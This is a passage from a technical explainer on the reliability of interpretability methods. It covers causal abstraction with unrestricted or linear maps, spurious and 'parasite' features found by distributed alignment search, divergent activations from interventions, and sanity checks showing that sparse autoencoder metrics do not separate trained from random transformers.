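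The general proof has the same two stages. Sutter and colleagues first choose coordinates that each identify the layer's whole state. They then define the map backwards for the combinations of coordinates that only interventions produce, sending each to unused activations that give the required output. Injectivity allows the coordinates to identify the input, and surjectivity ensures that suitable activations exist. Slightly changing activations that clearly favour one output leaves that output in the lead, so there are uncountably many suitable activations. This is enough for every combination if the inputs are countable, because the combinations are then countable too. The network must already solve the task, because the map has no effect when nobody intervenes and so cannot correct an ordinary wrong answer.

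With several layers, the map for each layer must also handle the states that earlier interventions produced. Four inputs and one variable per layer give up to 16 combinations in the first layer, 256 in the second and 65,536 in the third. The number of digits needed to label them doubles with each layer, much as the records tripled in Chalmers' machine with three parts. This growth doesn't affect the proof, because a real number can hold unlimited digits. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and researchers can only train maps of limited size.

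### Maps that researchers can train

The theorem does not say whether anyone can find such a map from limited data, or whether it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. To see what happens in practice, they compared three kinds of map on interventions that they had not used for training:

- the *identity map*, which leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones;
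- a rotation, as in distributed alignment search;
- a *reversible network*, which repeatedly adds to one half of the vector a learned function of the other half, and can undo each step by subtracting.

A reversible network can represent more complicated maps if it has more layers.

The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task and the algorithms that compare objects within pairs. When the map was a rotation, scores dropped by the third layer, which had seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With a ten-layer reversible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network, the most flexible map scored over 80% in the best of five runs (guessing would score about 50%). As the network trained, simpler maps also scored better.

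A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task had three pairs of objects, and the answer was yes if the second pair matched and so did at least one of the others. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether either of the other pairs does, then answers yes only if both checks succeed. These algorithms use different information, because if only the second pair matches, both checks in the first algorithm fail and their results don't reveal that it matched.

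Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, each to use a different algorithm in its second layer. They rewarded each network when swapping the values of chosen neurons had the right effects. With rotations, the correct algorithm scored close to 100% in that layer, while the incorrect one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With reversible maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in both networks, so unlike rotations, these maps could not show which algorithm each network had been trained to use.

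They then tested language models on indirect object identification, where the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm had a single variable for whether the giver was the first or second person named. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and intervened on half the dimensions of the middle layer. With reversible maps, IIA reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

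The two smallest models could not do the task even after training. The algorithm still aligned with them, but it aligned better with their untrained versions, so the best-scoring models included untrained ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of the small trained models had become concentrated in a few directions, which made the information harder for the map to use.

The theorem assumes that the network answers correctly, so it doesn't cover models that can't do the task. Such models can still have a high IIA, because IIA measures only what happens after a swap. Suppose the network in the four-input example wrongly answered no to (0, 0). With some maps, all 12 swaps between different inputs could still give the answers the algorithm predicts. But the algorithm would not be a causal abstraction of the network under any map, because that also requires their answers to match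 when nobody intervenes. A high IIA therefore needs to be read alongside the network's ordinary accuracy.

The researchers also followed the largest model through training. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible map scored nearly 100% at every step, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later. The rotation's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but said they could not formally justify the intuition. The rotation's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn some of the task.

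In these experiments, the same names could appear in the training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the reversible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored 100% on the trained one. The rotation also did reasonably well on the trained model. On the untrained model, the reversible map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than a general distinction between givers and receivers.

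### The theorem as a recipe for control

Geiger and colleagues see some good news in the theorem. They compare it to results showing that any agent with certain abilities must have a corresponding internal structure. The proof also shows how to control a network through human concepts such as "same shape", one variable at a time, and they consider such control a mark of a good explanation. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some invertible map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. But they acknowledge a widespread intuition that some of these matches are not real, and suggest that predicting behaviour on new inputs may require limits on the map.

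In the four-input example, this kind of control is of little use, because we had to work out the algorithm's answer to every swap before choosing activations that would make the network produce it. We could have overwritten the network's output directly with the same effect. A learned map that works on new inputs would be more useful, since nobody would have to work out those answers in advance, but the map itself might then be doing much of the computation.

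Controlling one variable can also require a complicated change to the network. The previous section's circuit stores E₁ (whether the first pair match) and the final answer, but not E₂ (whether the second pair match). To set E₁ to "different" without changing E₂, we must overwrite E₁ and replace the function that computes the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair and outputs yes if they differ. In this circuit, then, "different" is represented by an operation on the network rather than just a pattern of activations. Geiger and colleagues argue that this still meets Harding's three conditions for representation, so those conditions do not exclude unrestricted maps.

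Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the required interventions may be too complex for anyone to find or carry out. They say that Sutter and colleagues found these interventions strikingly difficult to identify, and could not identify them at all in networks with several layers. Most of the reported scores do not support this. Reversible maps scored nearly perfectly in all three layers of the hierarchical equality network for two of the three algorithms, and reached 100% in untrained language models with many layers.

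But a good map was sometimes hard to find. Sutter and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment on five versions of the largest model, trained from different random starting points, and found no good map for one of them even though it could do the task. For the smallest untrained model, the map did not improve between roughly 4,000 and 6,000 training steps, then improved suddenly. The small models also needed higher-precision numbers and a higher learning rate.

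The best example of a failure is the third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem suggests a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the map or the network was responsible. When they trained the reversible map on only 1,000 interventions, it scored over 99% on those interventions. With the usual 1.28 million, it scored no more than 55% even on its training data. So the map was apparently flexible enough to memorise a small set, but not to learn the whole function.

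They also checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network had not discarded the identity of the first object. But it had made the differences in activations very small. The table gives the average distance between the closest pairs of inputs they found.

| Where measured | Closest inputs that agree on E₁ and E₂ | Closest inputs that disagree on E₁ or E₂ |
|---|---|---|
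| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The second distance is about twice the first at the input, but about 45 times as large by layer 3. The trained network keeps inputs apart if they differ in whether the pairs match, and nearly merges those that differ only in which objects they contain. A map would have to magnify these tiny differences to recover the first object. Sutter and colleagues think this probably explains the low score, though they did not show that a larger map would succeed.

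If that is right, the score of a map with limited flexibility depends partly on which distinctions the network makes easy to use and partly on how flexible the map is. The dispute over how powerful probes should be therefore applies here too. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, while those who allow any map can match the network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They advise researchers to use linear maps when they have reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

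### A match that names the wrong cause

Limiting the map does not prevent every misleading match. For example, a tiny network with two smoke sensors might control a fire alarm. Each sensor reads 1 for smoke and 0 for none. A hidden unit copies the first sensor's reading, and the alarm sounds if the unit is 1. The second sensor has no effect, but the two sensors agree in all the recorded data.

Someone proposes an algorithm that stores the second sensor's reading and sounds the alarm if that value is 1. They match the stored value to the hidden unit. The table compares the network with the algorithm, where an output of 1 means that the alarm sounds.

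| Sensors | Intervention on the hidden unit | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | None | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows match, so the algorithm passes the test for causal abstraction on the recorded inputs, even though it has the wrong sensor as the cause of the alarm. The map only reads off individual values, so it isn't the source of the error. The data don't distinguish the real cause from something that merely accompanies it, as with the two units in the first section that always had the same activation.

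The algorithm's predictions are correct if we add the condition that the sensors agree, and one could defend this condition on the grounds that every causal model holds only for some range of inputs. But the algorithm still gives the wrong reason for those predictions. A single test with smoke at only one sensor would reveal the mistake, while interventions on the hidden unit never would as long as the sensors agree.

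## Spurious features found with linear maps

A rotation can't label every combination of inputs, which is how an unrestricted map fits any algorithm. But it can add two directions together, and this alone can make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units and outputs its own input:

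h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call its direction *disconnected*. The second unit would change the output if it varied, but it is 0 for every input, so they call its direction *dormant*.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units equally. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). They differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃, although h₃ has not changed. The size of the patch comes from the disconnected unit, and its effect on the output comes from the dormant unit. Patching either unit alone would not change the output.

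### Name positions and facts in GPT-2

Real transformers have many disconnected directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues chose an MLP layer that lies between two groups of heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. The earlier heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the later heads, called name movers, use this information. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP layer contributes little.

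Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on this layer to find one direction for the position of the name. They then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and patched along the rest. For comparison, they did the same in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, keeping only the part that the name movers use to determine where they attend. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name (above 100%, the preference reverses on average) and how often the model switched to the other name.

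| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the preference, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Most of the effect came from the ignored part of the direction, which separated the two name orders much better than the rest. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect and was similar to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. The same search therefore found a doubtful direction in the MLP layer and a well-supported one in the residual stream.

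The test sentences used different names and templates, so overfitting to particular names does not explain the effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, whatever the layer does.

The second case was factual recall in a larger model, GPT2-XL. DAS found directions in MLP layers that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the ignored part of these directions eliminated the effect, and patching the whole layer's activations did almost nothing.

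This may explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers where tracing finds little sign of it, which had puzzled Hase and colleagues. ROME adds a matrix, the product of two vectors, to a layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch along one direction, some edit of this kind changes the layer's output at the patched word in the same way. Conversely, in layers 20 to 35 they could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on one direction, and these interventions lost nearly all their effect without the ignored part. An edit can therefore give the model a new way to produce the answer, using a layer that never stored the fact.

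### Whether such directions are illusions

Makelov and colleagues called these directions illusions. The developers of DAS rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argued that inputs make activations vary in many directions, and later layers need not use all of them. Even a faithful direction will usually have a part that later layers ignore, so using that part is not in itself a fault.

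Wu and colleagues showed that h₃, the obviously correct direction in the three-unit network, also fails the test of removing the part of a direction that the output ignores. The output depends on activations only along (0, 2, 1), and the component of h₃'s direction along that vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original increase from 1 to 5.

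This figure depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the whole subspace that the remaining part spans, which requires rescaling the vector to length 1. The patch then gives 5, so h₃ passes, but the spurious direction also passes because its remaining part lies along (0, 2, 1) too. Without rescaling, the spurious direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the correct direction in this network, which supports the reply's broader point.

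Makelov and colleagues had noticed a related difficulty. If we rotate the coordinates of the three hidden units, the spurious direction can take the place of h₃, and h₃ becomes the mixture. They answer that doing this in GPT-2 would mean mixing an MLP layer's activations with the residual stream, and that researchers have good reasons to treat the two as separate.

The two groups also disagreed about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues reproduced the IOI results and found an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, so nobody following their method would have concluded that the MLP layer stores the name's position. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely determines the answer, and that three components with an effect this size would reliably change it.

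Wu and colleagues replied that a reduction of about 50% can be trivial, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. The IOI prompts are different, because the model favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average. Still, because the IIA is low, this illusion would mislead only researchers who rely on partial effects.

Their stronger objection is to the factual recall experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. The implied algorithm just returns the source's answer, and many directions can do that. Training directions on many facts and testing them on others would have given better evidence about how DAS behaves in normal use.

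Alternatively, the MLP layer may contain two directions for the name's position whose effects normally cancel out. A patch along one of them would then reveal a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out, and that there is no agreed definition of a true mechanistic explanation. They think it unlikely because random weights produce the same result, and because it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating components had a hidden role.

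### Parasite features

A spurious feature doesn't need a direction that the network ignores. Several of the researchers who had proved the theorem about unrestricted maps later described a wider class in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). It involves two kinds of direction in a layer's activations h:

- A *discriminative direction* u separates inputs by some property. For a threshold d > 0, u·h is above d for every input with the property and below −d for every input without it.
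- A *steering direction* w controls some aspect of the output. For a threshold s > 0, the network gives one kind of output whenever w·h is above s, and the other kind whenever it is below −s.

An alignment map finds a *parasite feature* if it uses differences along u to push activations along w, even though the network processes the two independently. Sutter and colleagues don't formally define "independently", but they suggest it is enough that the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, or that moving along u doesn't affect how the network responds to w.

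The main example is an invented rule of grammar in which the gender of the subject determines the number of the verb. "The man next to the counter" would take "is", and "The woman next to the counter" would take "are". English has no such rule, so we would not expect a competent language model to follow it. But the model does represent gender, which it needs for pronouns, and it has directions that affect the number of a verb.

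In a toy version, the network's state is (g, n), where g is +1 for a feminine subject and −1 for a masculine one, and n represents number. The verb is plural if n is positive and singular otherwise, so gender has no effect on it. All the prompts have singular subjects, so n is always −1. We choose the coordinates

z₁ = g, z₂ = n − g

and match z₁ to the variable in the invented rule. This map is linear and invertible, since g = z₁ and n = z₁ + z₂.

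| Base (g, n) | Source (g, n) | z after copying z₁ | New (g, n) | Verb | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine (−1, −1) | Feminine (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Plural | Plural |
| Feminine (1, −1) | Masculine (−1, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | Singular | Singular |
| Feminine (1, −1) | Feminine (1, −1) | (1, −2) | (1, −1) | Singular | Plural |

When the map copies z₁ and holds z₂ = n − g fixed, a swap that changes the gender g also changes the number n by the same amount. IIA is 100% if we score only swaps across genders. This restriction matters because a swap between two feminine prompts (last row) changes nothing, so the verb stays singular although the rule requires a plural.

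### When a linear map can find one

Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can join a discriminative direction to a steering direction under three conditions. Both directions must exist, which accounts for two of the conditions. The third is that the activations must be sufficiently separated:

gap / spread > (max + s) / 2d

"Gap" is the smallest distance along w from any activation to either threshold, ±s. "Spread" is the largest difference along u between two inputs in the same group, and "max" is the largest distance along w from any activation to zero. The directions w and u also can't lie on the same line.

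For example, let g range from 0.9 to 1.1 for feminine subjects and from −1.1 to −0.9 for masculine ones, keep n at −1, and set s to 0.1. Suppose the map raises n by λ for every unit by which g rises. A swap from feminine to masculine must raise n by more than 1.1 to take it past the threshold, and g may differ by as little as 1.8 between the genders, so λ must be above 0.61. A swap within a gender must move n by less than 0.9, and g may differ by as much as 0.2, so λ must be below 4.5. Any value in between works, including the toy example's value of 1. The condition compares these two limits, and here the upper limit is well above the lower one.

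The proof shows that swaps within a group don't change the network's output. The unchanged output matches the algorithm's only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers in ordinary runs. A model that can add does this for addition but not for the invented rule, which is why the third row of the table fails.

A rotation has less freedom because it has to read and write along the same direction. If that direction is at an angle θ to the gender axis, copying the value along it from (1, −1) to (−1, −1) raises n by 2 cos θ sin θ. This is at most 1, so n rises from −1 to at most 0 and the verb stays singular. If the network represented gender by ±2 instead of ±1, n could rise by 2 and the rotation would succeed. Sutter and colleagues proved a second theorem for rotations, which requires the groups to be further apart and to vary less internally.

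### Gender, carrying and sentiment in language models

Sutter and colleagues searched for parasite features in real models using maps slightly freer than a rotation. Each map rotates the whole activation vector, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The researchers swapped only the first coordinate.

They first tried the invented rule on Pythia-1b, a language model with about one billion parameters. They trained the map on 400 pairs of prompts and tested it on 50 others. Training included pairs with the same gender, for which the output was supposed to stay the same. The freer map strongly controlled the verb's number in many layers, while a rotation had weaker effects. The result resembles the earlier finding that DAS can use the difference between singular and plural subjects to make a model produce "dog" or "give".

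The second test replaced the invented rule with a more plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition. When people add 27 and 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so they carry one to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might also compute a carry variable. If so, copying it from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but researchers had failed to match a carry variable to the model using rotations. The freer map did match one, most accurately at layer 20.

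Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the model has a carry variable that rotations were too limited to find.

The first is that the same method could link carrying to changes in the answer that make no arithmetical sense. They trained maps to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and each map was at least 96.6% accurate. No sensible method of addition changes the sum by 7 when the ones digits add up to more than 9, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries.

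They also moved randomly chosen prompts to many points in the plane formed by the map's two special coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For both the invented rule and the carry variable, the two groups of prompts were separated along one diagonal, and the regions that produced different outputs were separated along the other. The discriminative and steering directions were therefore roughly perpendicular. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement. Singular prompts lay in the region that produced singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produced plural ones, so a single direction could both discriminate and steer.

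The third reason comes from ablation. If Llama needed the subspace for addition, removing it should cause errors.

| Subspace removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The two dimensions found by the map | 98.8% |
| Two random dimensions (average of 10 trials) | 99.12% |

The subspace is evidently not necessary for addition, but this test is weaker than the other two. Sutter and colleagues note that self-repair could compensate for the loss of a part that the model normally uses. They also accept that Llama may represent the carry elsewhere in a non-linear form. They could not run the test on the invented rule because there was no performance to lose.

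In another task, Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. The map learned to use whether the subject was food or entertainment, which should be irrelevant. On new sentences, swapping this property made the intended judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The effect was not perfectly specific to this property, since swaps within a category also shifted the judgement.

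Most of these results depended on the extra freedom of linear maps, but rotations can also find spurious features. The table shows the invented rule's strongest effect in any layer of two other models, measured as the natural logarithm of the change in odds.

| Model | Rotation | Slightly freer map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 | 2.83 |

In GPT-2 medium, a rotation changed the odds by a factor of about 13. Sutter and colleagues did not establish whether the rotation had found a parasite feature.

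The illusions that Makelov and colleagues describe are a special case of parasite features. In general, the network may use the discriminative direction for something else, so Wu and colleagues' defence of ignored directions doesn't settle whether the feature is real. To settle that, researchers have to decide whether the network processes the two directions independently. This is easy for gender and verb number because we know English grammar, but for the carry variable, researchers ran the experiment to discover how the two directions are related.

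### Swaps that produce abnormal activations

In the toy example, the swap produced the state (1, 1), which none of the prompts produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that such abnormal states are too common for their presence alone to show that a feature is spurious. DAS, adding the difference between two class averages, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions all moved activations away from their normal distribution.

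Patching single coordinates makes activations outside the normal region almost unavoidable. Suppose normal activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that repeated patching will eventually produce points outside any region except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

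Such a *divergent representation* is often harmless. If later layers ignore the abnormal part, or respond only to the sign of an activation whose size has changed, the rest of the computation is unaffected. It is harmful, or *pernicious* in their terms, if it activates a hidden pathway that normal inputs never use. One of their examples has a unit that computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This unit is 0 for all four normal inputs, two from class A and two from class B. One class B input has the activations (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's value to 0.5. That value alone makes the network answer A. The intervention therefore produces the expected answer through a unit that the network doesn't use to recognise real members of class A.

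That undermines a claim about how the network normally recognises class A, but not a claim that adding this vector can control the answer. An abnormal activation may also change the output in other contexts even if it has no visible effect in the prompts tested.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps swapped activations close to the average of normal activations with the same variable values. In the Alpaca price-comparison experiment, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. On artificial data, a version of the penalty helped the map transfer to classes it had not been trained on. They caution that even a smaller divergence can still activate hidden pathways.

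*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how well researchers could detect such pathways by planting some in four language models. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had relied on them. For most kinds of planted pathway, the pathway supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of the cases where DAS successfully changed "he" to "she" or the reverse. For subject–verb agreement, that share of successes ranged from almost none in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

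Measuring how far a patched activation lay from its nearest normal neighbours did not reveal these cases. On the gender task, successes that relied on planted pathways tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen had better results with later layers. They forced each later neuron back into the range it has in normal runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but usually poorly when only the combination of values was unusual.

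They then applied this check to the same models without planted pathways. With ordinary patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. The share was higher only when they barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B. In one of these tests, on subject–verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes depended on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the model's true mechanism and because later layers may compensate when neurons are forced back into range.

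The low rate elsewhere is evidence only against pathways that push single neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that kept every neuron within its range, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on them. Parasite features may be just as hard to catch, because a swap can change a singular prompt's activations to ones that are normal for a plural prompt.

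## Features found without labels, and tests on random networks

Probes and alignment maps start from a concept that a researcher has chosen, and a flexible enough search will find that concept in any network. Researchers can try to avoid this by first looking for directions that describe the activations compactly, and only then working out what each one means. The usual tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

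The method assumes *superposition*, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list z, with one number per feature, and then tries to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. For a layer with 2,304 activations, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features. Training usually minimises the average of

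‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z times a constant λ, and it pushes most of those values to 0. Some versions instead keep only the k largest values.

Suppose a layer's first activation stands for "red" and its second for "square", so a red square gives (1, 1). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild this vector at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) can also rebuild it, at strength 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. If red squares are common, the loss therefore favours a feature for "red square", even if later layers use colour and shape separately, because the loss does not depend on how the network uses the activations. Joshi and colleagues also point out that finding one sparse set of directions does not show that it is the only one.

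### Naming the features

The features come without names. Korznikov and colleagues followed a common automatic procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages of text in which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second language model, with 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Score the description by how often that model correctly predicts which passages activate the feature.

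This score measures how well the description correlates with the feature's activity. It does not test whether the feature affects the output, so Joshi and colleagues class it as evidence from the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. It also relies on a flexible map, this time from features to words, because the description can be any English phrase.

Even a wrong name can score well. Suppose a feature responds only to dogs, but the language model calls it "animals". The second model will correctly accept all 50 passages about dogs. If three of the 50 random passages mention other animals, it will wrongly accept only those three and score 97%.

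### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What they changed |
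|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised | Replaced all weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
| Randomised except for word vectors | Did the same, but kept the trained vectors for words |
| Untrained | Used the weights from before training |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred |

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe each one. The model then had to use each description to distinguish passages with the feature's activating words marked from passages with other words marked.

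In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Two sample features from the trained model's first layer had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97, and two from the control's first layer each had 0.50. At the smallest model sizes, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two model sizes tested.

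Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, because most of the random networks' features responded to only one or a few words. One feature of an untrained network responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, running shoes or training simulators. The language model described it partly as nouns for people who train others. In the trained network, some features responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions.

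A random network can have such features because it preserves some of the structure of its input. If the input is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are nonzero, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active, but in new directions. Random layers may also create sparsity. In a toy experiment, a random network's outputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely when its input was Gaussian noise as when it was built from sparse features. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

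One could therefore object that the autoencoder's features are accurate for the random network, since that network does keep words apart. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. They conclude only that a high average score does not show that the features come from learned computation, and they do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained networks.

Earlier studies had also found clear differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess. The one-layer result fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. To explain the chess result, Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because most words are rare and a rare word already corresponds to a concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

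### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In their main comparison, they gave each feature a random direction and let training move it only while its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts, such as changing the model's output to put Paris in Japan while keeping French as the city's language, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

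The restricted autoencoders could still learn a good deal while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting directions. A direction with that similarity to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Freezing the directions completely is a cleaner test, and it lowered some scores. Explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder. In another, the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But the best single feature for detecting a concept such as sentiment was about as accurate as before. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance, since some of the tens of thousands of features will correlate with almost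 any concept.

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, chiefly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the activations.

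### Detecting a concept and steering with it

If a feature's name describes what the feature does, strengthening the feature should make the named concept appear in the model's text. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this, called *steering*, separately from detection. They took 500 concepts from the automatically generated names of autoencoder features in two Gemma language models and had another model write example texts for each concept.

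For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't, including some that used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it was 0 if any of them was 0. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

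| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept's name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (a form of finetuning) | – | 0.615 |

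The probe and the difference in means were equally good at detection, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. For autoencoders, picking the feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered the steering score. Counting words worked well for detection without using the model's activations, so a high detection score is little evidence of how the model works.

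A small example shows how a good detector can steer badly. Let c be the concept and n an unrelated signal, and suppose that a layer computes

h₁ = c + n, h₂ = n

The best detector is h₁ − h₂, with direction (1, −1), because it equals c exactly. But adding (1, −1) to the activations also lowers h₂, so a later layer that reads n from h₂ gets the wrong value. When c changes in ordinary runs, the activations move along (1, 0), which is also the direction that the difference in means would give. Adding (1, 0) changes c without changing n.

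A feature can therefore detect a concept well but steer the model poorly, though poor steering does not prove that the model ignores the feature. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions, which lowers the overall score. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the autoencoders' poor results to the features' automatically generated names, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract patterns.

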